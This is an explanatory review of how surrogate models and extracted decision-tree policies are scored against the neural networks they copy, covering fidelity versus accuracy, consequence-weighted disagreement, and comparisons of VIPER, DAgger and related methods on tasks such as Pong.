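# Which disagreements between a model and its explanation matter

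## What does it mean for an explanation to agree with a model?

A surrogate is a simpler model that stands in for a more complicated one, usually because nobody can read the complicated one. A modern neural network computes its output from millions of learned numbers or more, and a doctor or an engineer who read those numbers would learn nothing about why the network gave a particular answer. One response, already common in the 1990s, is to build a surrogate small enough to read, run it on the same inputs as the network and check how often the outputs match. If they nearly always match, people treat the surrogate as an explanation of the network. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications that propose ways of scoring explanations. For readable surrogates, 34 of those publications propose comparing outputs and only three propose comparing internal workings.

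Surrogates come in several forms, one of which is a decision tree. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes an algorithm called VIPER, which copied a network that plays the video game Pong into a tree with fewer than 1,000 nodes. The tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the game that ends in a move.

A circuit is a subset of a network's own components that researchers claim carries out a particular task. Suppose a language model continues "The keys on the table" with "are" rather than "is", and a researcher thinks a few dozen components are responsible. She ablates all the others, replacing their activity with a substitute value such as their average over many unrelated sentences, then checks whether the remaining components still produce "are". If they do, the circuit's output matches the full model's on this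 sentence, and circuit researchers call this match faithfulness.

A local fit covers a much smaller range of inputs. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and the applicant wants to know why. An analyst makes up several thousand slightly altered applications, some with a little more income or a little less debt, collects the model's output on each, and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula only has to hold near this one applicant. LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation methods, also query the model on altered inputs. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) defines a local surrogate as a function that replicates the model in some region of the input space.

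### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate reproduces the model's outputs, whether or not those outputs are right. Accuracy is how closely the surrogate matches the right answers. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) reported both for TREPAN, a program that queries a trained network and builds a decision tree from its outputs. On heart-disease records, the trees agreed with the networks on 94.1% of test cases and classified 81.8% correctly. On a set of DNA sequences, the trees' accuracy was higher than their fidelity, at 87.6% compared with 85.7%.

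Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, explained why a surrogate's fidelity and accuracy can conflict. When the network is wrong about an input, a surrogate that copies its answer gains fidelity but loses accuracy, and one that gives the right answer does the opposite. If there are more than two possible answers, the surrogate can also lose both by giving a different wrong answer. A surrogate with perfect fidelity copies all the network's answers, so its accuracy is exactly the network's.

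A surrogate can match a model closely and still predict real outcomes much less accurately than the model does. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. He scored everything with R², the share of variation that a prediction accounts for, where 1 is perfect. The surrogate scored 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the actual costs. The network scored 0.87 against the actual costs, and even a linear model fitted directly to the data did better than the surrogate, scoring 0.78.

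Accuracy can also inflate fidelity. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) studies distillation, which means training one network (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). It gives the example of three unrelated classifiers that are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. The second therefore looks like a better copy of the third than the first does, although neither is a copy. As a check, Stanton and colleagues train another student by the same procedure from an unrelated teacher. If both students match the original teacher equally well, the match shows only that all of them tend to be right.

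Later work on distillation has not settled how closely fidelity correlates with performance. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong positive correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and the benefit of distillation, although agreement never reached 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between agreement and student performance in language models working on reasoning problems. The first paper counts matching labels and the second measures how similar the student's and teacher's written answers are, so the results may not conflict. Either way, a fidelity score is poor evidence about accuracy, and the two need to be measured separately.

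### The common scores

Four scores account for much of the practice. Write f(x) for the model's output on input x and g(x) for the surrogate's.

- The agreement rate is the share of inputs on which f(x) and g(x) are the same answer, each input counting equally. Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, use it for classifiers.
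- The mean squared difference is the average of (f(x) − g(x))², for outputs that are numbers.
- R² is 1 minus the mean squared difference divided by the variance of f(x). A surrogate that always outputs the model's average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) applies it to artificial data generated around the input of interest.
- KL divergence compares two whole probability distributions. It adds up, over all possible answers y, the quantity p(y) × log(p(y)/q(y)), where p is the model's probability for y and q the surrogate's. It is zero when the distributions are identical.

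These scores can give conflicting results for the same surrogate. If a model gives a loan applicant a 0.9 chance of repaying and the surrogate gives 0.6, both predict repayment, so the agreement rate counts them as a match. But the squared difference is 0.09 and the KL divergence is about 0.23 (with natural logarithms). *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) makes the same point with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99, which round to the same yes-or-no label.

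Every score also involves a judgment about which errors are serious. Squaring the errors makes one miss of 10 count as much as a hundred misses of 1. For numerical outputs, Munoz and colleagues divide each miss by the larger of the two outputs, so a miss of 10 on a prediction of 100 counts the same as a miss of 1,000 on a prediction of 10,000. Those two misses are hardly equivalent for a bank with money at stake.

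### A general formula

All of this fits into one expression. The disagreement between a surrogate and a model is the expected value of

w(x) × d(f(x), g(x)),

where x comes from a stated evaluation distribution. The distance d says how far apart two outputs are, and the weight w says how much a disagreement on input x matters. Set d to 1 when the outputs differ and 0 when they match, set w to 1 everywhere, and the result is the disagreement rate, which is 1 minus the agreement rate. The agreement rate is thus a weighted score like any other. Its weight happens to be flat, and a flat weight is a judgement that a mistake on any one input is as bad as a mistake on any other.

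The evaluation distribution is the distribution of inputs over which fidelity is averaged. Burger stresses that it can differ from the distribution that produced the data for fitting the surrogate. In a synthetic test, he fitted surrogates around 50 points where a classifier was close to undecided, then scored them on fresh random inputs scattered around each point. The mean squared difference was 0.0536 overall, but about twice as large, 0.1094, close to the points that the surrogates were meant to explain. Only 4.3% of the random inputs fell that close, so they had little effect on the average. The overall figure correctly describes the whole sampled region, and Burger does not call it wrong, but a reader may not care about that region.

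Changing an input's weight has nearly the same effect as changing how often the evaluation distribution produces it. A weight of 5 is equivalent to drawing the input five times as often, apart from an overall scale factor. But if the distribution never produces an input, no weight can bring that input into the score. If the severity of an error depends on which wrong answer the surrogate gives, and not just on the input, it belongs in d instead of the weight. For example, approving a bad loan and refusing a good one may not be equally serious.

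A small example shows how much can turn on w. Two surrogates run on the same 10,000 inputs as the model they copy.

| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the model | 200 | 20 |
| Agreement rate | 98% | 99.8% |
| Cost of each disagreement | 1 | 100 |
| Total cost | 200 | 2,000 |
| Average cost per input | 0.02 | 0.2 |

B is clearly the better copy by agreement rate, with a tenth of A's disagreements. But its total cost is ten times higher, because its few disagreements fall on inputs where a mistake has a high cost, and A gets those inputs right. The last row is the general formula with w equal to the cost. This is consequence-weighted fidelity, which counts each disagreement in proportion to a stated cost.

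The ranking depends on giving each of B's disagreements a weight of 100, though. At a weight of 10 the two surrogates would tie, and at 5 B would have both fewer disagreements and a lower weighted total. Whoever prefers A has to defend the claim that each of B's 20 mistakes is more than ten times as bad as each of A's 200. Someone who only wants to guess the model's answer on a random input should use B whatever the weights are.

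### States, actions and values

In most applications, somebody has to decide by hand how much each disagreement matters. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, comes closest to providing this information automatically, and much of the evidence on weighting disagreements comes from that field. A state is the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the ball and paddle in Pong and the ball's speed. An action is a move available in that state. A policy, such as the trained network, is a rule that gives an action for each state.

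The state value V(s) is the total reward expected from state s under a given policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and then following that policy. If the policy always picks the same action in s, V(s) equals Q(s,a) for that action. Murphy, in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), calls the difference Q(s,a) − V(s) the advantage of a. V(s) − Q(s,a) is therefore the expected loss in reward from taking a once and then returning to the policy.

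Lost reward is a natural measure of how much a disagreement matters. Suppose the network can expect 10 more points in each of two states. In one, the ball is far away, and moving the paddle the wrong way lowers the expectation to 9.9. In the other, the ball is about to pass the paddle, and the wrong move lowers it to 2. The agreement rate counts the two mistakes equally, but the first loses 0.1 points and the second loses 8. A state like the second, where the choice of action makes a large difference to later reward, is called a critical state.

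This way of measuring the loss from a disagreement assumes that the network takes over again after the surrogate makes one wrong move, which does not happen when the surrogate plays by itself. The loss can also be negative, since a network is seldom perfect and the surrogate may happen to choose a better move.

Bewley (2020) points out in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* that sequences of decisions also make it harder to choose the states on which to evaluate a surrogate. Each action affects the next state, so a surrogate that chooses its own actions drifts into states the network would never have reached. One can average fidelity over the states the network visits, those the surrogate visits, or a hand-picked set of interesting ones, and the three averages will generally differ.

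### Replacing a model and explaining it

Which average to use and how much each disagreement should count depend on what the surrogate is for. Zhou argued that if people extract rules to replace the network, the rules should be evaluated on accuracy and not fidelity. If they instead want to learn how the network works and will keep using it, he considered fidelity the key measure and accuracy useless. Bewley applies the same distinction to policies, with reward in place of accuracy, and like Zhou rejects any compromise between the two aims.

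Bastani and colleagues extract a decision tree to replace the network. Existing tools can prove properties of a decision tree that are very hard to prove of a network, and the proof is useful only if the tree is what runs. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) also copies a policy into a decision tree, but it uses the tree to produce a description of what the agent does, and the original policy still chooses the actions.

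High fidelity does not guarantee a good replacement. Bewley cites his earlier work on decision trees that copied car-driving policies. The largest trees matched the original policies on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as effective at avoiding crashes.

When a surrogate replaces the model, the harm from a disagreement is easy to understand because the surrogate's mistakes have direct effects, such as a paddle missing the ball or a car hitting something. When the surrogate only explains the model, the model still makes every decision, and the surrogate's mistakes do harm only through what people come to believe. For example, if a linear formula wrongly attributes a loan applicant's refusal to her debts, she may pay them off, reapply and be refused again. Reward functions don't measure this harm, which depends on who reads the explanation and what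 they do next. Burger declines to set a threshold for acceptable error on the grounds that it depends on the application and its consequences.

Some recent work does not follow this division. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) fits a linear policy to an expert network to explain what the expert is doing, but it guides the fit with advantage, a measure of reward. It argues that a linear policy can imitate only part of a complex expert, so the fit has to concentrate on the aspects that matter most for achieving similar returns. Zhou and Bewley would presumably object that returns are irrelevant if the expert is going to stay in use. But their advice to maximise fidelity does not specify which part of the expert a small surrogate should give up, and an unweighted score also makes that choice, by favouring whatever is common.

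## How can a surrogate agree almost everywhere and still fail?

An extracted policy can agree with the model close to 100% of the time and still fail. A single wrong action can lose most of the remaining reward at once, or it can put the policy in a state where nobody has compared it with the model.

### How a copied policy drifts

Imitation learning trains one policy to act like another, called the teacher or expert, which may be a person, a planning program or a trained network. In policy extraction, the teacher is the network and the learner is the surrogate. In behaviour cloning, the simplest method, researchers run the teacher, record each state it visits and the action it takes there, and fit the surrogate to those pairs like any other classifier.

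All of those pairs come from states the teacher visits, but a surrogate that takes control can reach other states. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cloned a human player's steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. Training on more laps of human driving did not make the kart fall off less often. The laps were nearly all alike, so they included few examples of recovering from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a near-optimal planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The cloned controller often got stuck against an obstacle because it had no examples of how to get free.

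Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the harm from a surrogate's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the surrogate disagrees with the teacher on a fraction ε of the states the teacher visits. The surrogate's total penalty is then at most T²ε higher than the teacher's. One factor of T arises because the surrogate can make a mistake at any step, so the probability of at least one mistake is at most Tε. The other arises because a single mistake may leave the surrogate in unfamiliar states for all the remaining steps. With T = 100 and 99.9% agreement, the bound is 10 out of a possible 100. With 99% agreement, the bound is 100, so it doesn't rule out even the largest possible difference.

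Errors grow quadratically with the length of the task in some problems, but not all. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that cloning can avoid this growth if it uses a logarithmic loss, which depends on how much probability the learner gives to the teacher's action. When they cloned a simulated walking robot and an Atari player, longer tasks did not widen the gap in normalised reward. However, their proof assumes that the learner is able to reproduce the teacher exactly, and a small decision tree cannot reproduce a large network. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that the errors of cloned policies did depend strongly on the length of the task, and suggests that the more fundamental cause may be a learner too limited to express the teacher, not a shortage of data. Readable surrogates would be prone to this problem because they are limited on purpose.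 When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, errors can compound exponentially, and changing the learning procedure alone does not prevent it, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025).

### Collecting states from the surrogate

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Run the teacher and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
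2. Fit a surrogate to the records.
3. Run the surrogate, record the states it reaches, and look up what the teacher would have done in each of them.
4. Add these to all the earlier records, fit a new surrogate to everything, and return to step 3.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the surrogate that performs best in validation.

After 15 rounds of about 1,000 new data points each, DAgger produced a controller that never fell off the floating track. It is still widely used, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it as a standard method for reducing compounding errors. It suits policy extraction especially well because a network, unlike a human driver, can label any number of states with little effort. But it requires a safe place to run the surrogate while it still performs badly.

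The guarantee for DAgger replaces T²ε with uTε. Here ε is the disagreement rate on states the surrogates themselves visit, and u, which Foster and colleagues call the recoverability parameter, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If the teacher can always recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to T. If the teacher may never recover from a wrong action, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic in T again.

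The guarantee also assumes a "no-regret" learning method, meaning one whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. ε must also be achievable, because the bound is of little use if no policy of the permitted kind does well on the visited states. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, makes both points and adds that the bounds do not guarantee performance with finite data.

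Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, raise a different objection. DAgger may add states that the teacher never encounters, yet these still affect the structure of the tree. If the tree will replace the network, the states are still worth adding. But if the tree only has to explain a network that stays in use, some of its branches will describe what the network would do in situations it never encounters. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* nevertheless uses DAgger to build its explanatory trees.

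DAgger changes the states on which agreement is measured, but it still weights every disagreement equally. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of learning to drive near the edge of a cliff. Suppose that once the car has gone over, the expert holds the wheel straight. That is very easy to imitate, so a surrogate that drives off the cliff immediately can achieve a high agreement rate on the states it visits. Collecting states from the surrogate does not fix this, and may even favor a surrogate that crashes.

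### Measuring a disagreement by lost reward

Bastani and colleagues, whose VIPER algorithm copied a Pong-playing network into a tree, score a surrogate in state s by

V(s) − Q(s, surrogate's action).

Both values are the teacher's, so the formula assumes that the teacher takes over again after this one action. A surrogate playing alone never gets that help, but the losses still add up to exactly the reward it gives up when summed over the surrogate's own trajectory.

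Suppose the surrogate passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on for T steps, collecting reward R(s) in each state. For simplicity, assume nothing in the environment is random.

1. The action value is the reward in the current state plus what the teacher would collect from the next one: Q(sₜ, surrogate's action) = R(sₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁).
2. The loss at step t is therefore V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁) − R(sₜ).
3. When these losses are added up, the value subtracted at each step reappears with a plus sign at the next step, and the two cancel. Only the first and last values survive, leaving V(s₀) − V(s_T) minus all the reward the surrogate collected.
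4. The task is over after T steps, so V(s_T) is zero. The sum is V(s₀) minus the surrogate's total reward.

V(s₀) is what the teacher would have earned from the start, so the sum is the teacher's reward minus the surrogate's. If the environment is random, the same steps hold on average. The result also holds for a flawed teacher, as long as the sum includes any negative losses.

This is easier to see with a series of games, an approach that follows a proof by Ross and colleagues. The teacher plays all of the first game. In the second, the surrogate makes the first move and the teacher plays the rest. In the third, the surrogate makes the first two moves, and so on until the surrogate plays alone. V − Q is the expected loss in score from each additional decision the surrogate makes. Adding these losses gives the expected difference in score between the first game and the last.

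### A chain where the better surrogate nearly always disagrees

Bastani and colleagues built a game in which the agreement rate and the lost reward give opposite rankings. Its size depends on a number k. With k = 9, it has 19 positions in a row, numbered −9 to 9, and a limit of 30 steps. The player starts at position 0 and chooses left, right or down at each step. Going down from position −8 leads to a goal worth 30. Position 9, at the right-hand end, is worth slightly less, say 29.5, and nothing else earns a reward. The game ends early if the player collects either reward, steps off the left-hand end or chooses an action that is unavailable at the current position.

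The teacher goes left until it reaches −8, then goes down and collects 30. It would also turn back towards that goal from any position up to 8 and have time to reach it. We can compare two crude surrogates, one that always goes left and one that always goes right.

| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made | 10 | 10 |
| Agreements with the teacher | 9 | 1 |
| Reward earned | 0 | 29.5 |
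| Sum of V − Q | 30 | 0.5 |

The always-left policy passes through positions 0 to −9. It disagrees with the teacher only at −8, where it walks past the goal and then off the end, and that one disagreement loses all 30 points. The always-right policy passes through positions 0 to 9. It disagrees with the teacher at the first nine, where the teacher would go left, and agrees at position 9, where right is the only move available. The first eight disagreements lose nothing, because the teacher could still turn round and collect 30. The ninth, the step from 8 to 9, gives up the larger reward for the smaller one and loses 0.5 points.

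Bastani and colleagues give the two disagreement rates as 1/T and 1 − 1/T, which would be 1/30 and 29/30 here. Counting steps gives 1/10 and 9/10 instead, but this doesn't change their conclusion about longer chains. With k = 99, the always-left policy agrees with the teacher at 99 of its 100 steps and earns none of the 300 available points.

The chain also shows that weighting disagreements by value doesn't remove the need to collect states from the surrogate's own trajectory. V − Q for the always-right policy sums to zero over the positions the teacher visits, 0 to −8, because the teacher could undo a single step to the right from any of them. If the reward at position 9 were 5 instead of 29.5, the always-right policy would lose 25 points, but the sum over the teacher's positions would still be zero.

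The always-right policy is still a poor explanation, because someone who believed that the network always goes right would be wrong about every move it actually makes. The example shows which surrogate is the better replacement for the network, and the agreement rate is a very poor guide to that.

### Comparing the guarantees

Q-DAgger is Bastani and colleagues' version of DAgger with action values in the loss. Leaving out smaller terms, the two guarantees on the reward lost are:

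- DAgger: at most uTε, where ε is a disagreement rate.
- Q-DAgger: at most Tε′, where ε′ is an average of disagreements weighted by what the worst action in each state would cost.

The second formula still includes u, but inside the average, so each state contributes its own potential cost instead of the highest potential cost anywhere. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. A wrong action can add 100 to the total cost in a few states and at most 1 in the rest. A surrogate disagrees with the teacher in 2% of the states it visits, but never in the states where a wrong action can add 100. The first formula gives 100 × 1,000 × 0.02 = 2,000, which is more than the highest total cost the task can have. The second gives at most 1,000 × 0.02 × 1 = 20. If the disagreements were all in the states where a wrong action can add 100, the second formula would be no better than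 the first.

Both guarantees require a no-regret learning method. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that none exists for decision trees, so VIPER is a heuristic that the theorem does not cover. The number of rounds the theorem requires also grows with the square of the product of T and the largest possible weight. For the 30-step chain, that is 810,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, while VIPER's run on Atari Pong used 80. The identity between summed losses and lost reward holds for any tree without these assumptions, as long as the teacher's values are correct.

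A measure that scores a finished surrogate accurately can still mislead one that is learning, even when the values it uses are correct. Ross and Bagnell describe a driver who can reach a goal by a short, narrow road between cliffs or by a longer, safe one. The expert takes the short road without difficulty. No policy available to the learner can stay on it, but some could manage the long one. If the long road adds 5 to the loss and a fall adds 100, the summed losses correctly rank the long road, at 5, ahead of the short one, at 100. But a learner that minimises the loss at the fork takes the short road and falls, because the loss there is 5 for the long road and 0 for the short one. Those values are calculated as if the expert will be driving from then on.

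Small trees are prone to a related problem. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that imitation is optimal in the limit only if the student can express whatever the teacher does. They ran VIPER on a frozen lake, a grid with holes to avoid. The small tree used some of its leaves to copy the teacher's behaviour on the right-hand side of the grid, where the tree's own policy never went, so it had too few remaining to avoid the holes on the left.

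### The weight that VIPER uses

VIPER doesn't train its trees on V(s) − Q(s, surrogate's action). Before fitting each tree, it resamples the collected states so that each one appears in proportion to

V(s) − the lowest Q(s,a) over all actions a.

This is the loss from the worst possible action, whichever action the surrogate takes. It is practical because a standard tree-learning program can use it without modification. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to teams of agents. Its weight is how much worse off an agent would be if it took the worst possible action instead of the expert's, averaged over what the other agents might do.

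The weight does pick out critical states. Bastani and colleagues give the example of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Once the pole falls, all later reward is lost, so states where a wrong push would topple it get a high weight. By concentrating on critical states, VIPER matched DAgger's score at Pong with much smaller trees. With only two actions, as in their version of the cart task, there is only one way to disagree with the teacher, so the weight equals the true loss whenever the teacher picks the better action.

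With three actions it can go wrong. Suppose a car is on a cliff road and a surrogate has to choose between these:

| Action | Q(s,a) | True loss | VIPER's weight if the surrogate picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight (teacher's choice) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Drift slightly towards the hillside | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Swerve over the edge | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Drifting is almost harmless, but VIPER penalises it as heavily as going over the edge. Suppose another state, at an ordinary junction, has a weight of 2 because the teacher's turn is worth 10 and every other action is worth 8. If a small tree can get only one of the two states right, the weights favour the cliff road because going over the edge is so bad, even if the tree would only drift there. In that case, getting the cliff road right gains 0.1 and loses 2 at the junction.

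The same thing happens in the chain. Going down is unavailable at most positions and ends the game with no reward, so the worst action loses 30 at every position from −8 to 8. The always-left policy has one disagreement, with a weight of 30, while the always-right policy has nine, with a total weight of 270. Both VIPER's weight and the agreement rate therefore favour the always-left policy, even though it is the one that earns nothing. This doesn't contradict Bastani and colleagues' theorem about the chain, which uses the true loss, but the theorem's result does not carry over to their practical algorithm.

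The weight has some justification, since it never understates a loss and nobody knows before fitting a tree which wrong action it will take. The alternative is to give the learner a separate cost for each action. Ross and Bagnell did this four years before VIPER with an algorithm called AggreVaTe, which runs the current surrogate up to a random moment, tries an action, lets the expert finish, and records the resulting cost. Li and colleagues criticise VIPER for only separating right actions from wrong ones, and build trees directly from the advantage of each action. A tree built this way can pick a compromise action. Suppose one leaf covers some states where the teacher goes left and going right is fatal, and others where the teacher goes right and going left is fatal. In all of them, braking is slightly worse than the teacher's choice. A learner that sees the cost of each action will choose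 to brake, but one that sees only the teacher's actions never will, because the teacher never brakes.

Measuring the reward lost to each disagreement separately also causes problems. Li and colleagues collect their states from the teacher, so the sum of these losses no longer exactly equals the lost reward, and they report that the pure advantage objective works only when the tree is large. For smaller trees they add a penalty for plain disagreement, which keeps the surrogate closer to the states the teacher visits. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli's *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* combines the same two terms for linear policies, starting from a theoretical bound. In that bound, the term for the difference between the two policies has a coefficient of γ/(2(1 − γ)³), where γ is the factor by which each step of delay discounts a reward. At γ = 0.99 this is 495,000. In practice they set the coefficient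 by hand, at 0.01 or 0.001 in their control experiments. So even methods designed to improve on plain agreement still rely on it, and theory gives little guidance on how much to weight it.

Recent applications differ on what to weight by. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) fits a tree to a policy for lowering the quality of a language-model service when demand is high. It uses the cost of the tree's action in each state, multiplied by how often that state occurs, and then simulates the tree to find its real cost. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) instead weights each squared difference between the teacher's action and the surrogate's by the return that followed. This gives more weight to states where things went well, but the choice of action may not matter much in those states. If the wind is so favourable that every turbine setting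 gives a high return, a disagreement gets a high weight even though it barely affects the return.

### Teachers without action values

All of these methods need action values, and many networks don't supply them. Policy-gradient training, for example, adjusts action probabilities directly and need not produce a Q-function. When there are no action values, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability the teacher gives each action. They did this for their cart-pole network and for one that plays a simplified version of Pong.

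The justification comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which assumes that a policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)). Taking logarithms gives

log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and V(s) is here the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s,a)) over all actions. The log-probability therefore differs from the action value only by an amount that is the same for every action in the state, and the gaps between actions come out right. Li and colleagues use the same assumption to obtain advantages for a simulated self-driving car.

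If the assumption is false, the weights measure the teacher's confidence instead of how much the choice of action matters. Suppose the teacher chooses one of two equally good moves 99.9% of the time. The gap between the log-probabilities is 6.9. In another state, one of two moves is disastrous and the teacher avoids it 90% of the time. The gap there is only 2.2, so the harmless state gets about three times the weight of the dangerous one. The summed losses also no longer equal lost reward, because log-probabilities are not in units of reward. Where a simulator is available, AggreVaTe avoids the assumption by trying an action and letting the teacher finish from there, but this requires many more runs.

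## Does weighting by consequences produce better extracted policies?

Few studies have directly compared weighted and unweighted policy extraction. The two clearest comparisons both used the video game Pong, but their results differed.

### Two experiments on Pong

Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with unweighted DAgger. Their teacher was a deep Q-network, which learns to estimate action values, and it played perfectly. Both methods built trees with maximum depths from 4 to 16. The score is points won minus points lost, so 0 is an even match and 21 is the maximum. The table gives the smallest tree that reached each score.

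| Score | VIPER | Unweighted DAgger | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes | 4 |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes | 27 |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes | 10 |

A VIPER tree with 127 nodes could score 20, while DAgger needed as many nodes just to tie its opponent. Smaller trees are also faster to check for robustness, which took under 3 seconds for the 769-node tree and 36 to 40 seconds for the 7,967-node tree. Bastani and colleagues say VIPER's trees are smaller "likely because" it prioritizes accuracy on critical states, but they don't test this directly, and the comparison covers only one game and one teacher.

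Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, did not find the same advantage. Their method, INTERPRETER, trains a tree to imitate a teacher and converts it into a short Python program. On Atari Pong, weighted and unweighted trees with the same number of nodes scored about the same on average. They say this contradicts the 2018 result, which they say came from Bastani and colleagues' own implementation of Pong. But according to the 2018 paper, that environment was also Atari Pong, with positions and speeds extracted from the screen. Other differences between the set-ups probably matter more.

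| | Bastani and colleagues | Kohler and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Deep Q-network | PPO, a policy-gradient method |
| Action values | Learned by the teacher | Log-probabilities as a substitute |
| Tests in the tree | One feature at a time | One feature, or the difference between two |
| Limit on size | Depth | Number of leaves |

Kohler and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for their result: poor action values, the tests that compare two features, and the limit on leaves.

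PPO does not learn action values, and log-probabilities can be a poor substitute. Experiments on simple control tasks partly tested the effect of poor action values by also using deep Q-networks as teachers. Weighted and unweighted trees had similar weighted losses whichever teacher they copied. But the Q-networks had not finished learning these tasks, so their action values may have been poor too. The experiments did not include the most important case, a well-trained Q-network playing Pong.

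Tests that compare two features could make weights less useful. A tree that tests one feature at a time cannot directly test whether the ball is above the paddle. It has to approximate the answer with a staircase of separate tests on the two heights, and weights help determine where the steps should be finest. If the tree can subtract one height from the other, it needs only one node for this comparison. One of Kohler and colleagues' Pong programs has only six if-statements and scores 15.5, although their method applies no weights to a PPO teacher by default. The experiments are not strictly comparable, but a better choice of tests may save as many nodes as weighting did in 2018. Checking this would require trying weights with both kinds of tree. Kohler and colleagues changed one component at a time in their Atari experiments, so they never ran VIPER's own combination of weights and single-feature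 tests.

Neither paper tests the effect of limiting leaves instead of depth, but some of the difference in 2018 may reflect the fact that the unweighted trees had not been pruned. Under a depth limit, a tree can keep splitting on every branch, including branches where the choice of action hardly matters. VIPER's resampling removes many of the states where the choice hardly matters, which leaves less to split. A leaf limit restricts the tree to its most useful splits, with or without weights.

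The weights may also have differed. VIPER uses V(s) minus the lowest action value, whereas the formula printed in the 2024 paper replaces V(s) with the average action value. If that is a plain average over actions, it can give more weight to states where a random mistake is less dangerous. Suppose one state has action values of 10, 0 and 0, and another has 10, 10 and 0. A random mistake is more dangerous in the first state. VIPER's weight is 10 in both, but the average-based weight is 3.3 in the first and 6.7 in the second.

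The two experiments show that weighting greatly reduced the number of nodes in one set-up but does not do so in every set-up.

### Comparisons since 2024

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, extracted about 40,000 policies, including linear formulas, trees and small networks. They used behaviour cloning, DAgger and Q-DAgger, which in their version uses VIPER's weight. Q-DAgger ranked best on Atari games, which is some evidence for weighting. But only about 400 of the policies played Atari, and the ranking pools all the games and all the kinds of policy, so it doesn't show how weighting affects a tree of a given size.

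DAgger performed best on simulated robots, but this is not evidence against weighting, because the weighted method, Q-DAgger, could not run with the teachers used there. On the simple control tasks, the copies almost always matched their teachers, so weighting could improve them little. The study gives clearer support for collecting states from the surrogate, since DAgger, which does this, beat behaviour cloning on both the control tasks and the robots.

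Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, compared his method, which turns a network into a list of logical rules, with a standard decision tree and a VIPER tree on control tasks. Both trees earned more reward than the rules, which lost in all 15 repetitions of the pole-balancing task. Because this comparison is between rules and trees, it provides little evidence about the effect of weighting.

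A critic is a network that estimates action values while the policy trains. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, used one to decide where a surrogate needs more detail. Their surrogate divides the state space into regions and fits a linear formula in each. After each round of fitting, the algorithm finds states where the critic gives the surrogate's action a low value, clusters them and starts new regions there. They compared this with starting new regions at random, using 20 runs per task.

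| Task | Teacher's return | Critic: return | Random: return | Critic: regions | Random: regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Mountain car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| Lunar lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 160.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
| Two-legged walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 195.1 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

The critic-driven version needed between a third and just over half as many regions. It earned about the same reward on three tasks and clearly more on the walker, though still far less than the teacher. Like VIPER's result on Pong, this suggests that using values to build a surrogate can make it smaller without making it perform worse.

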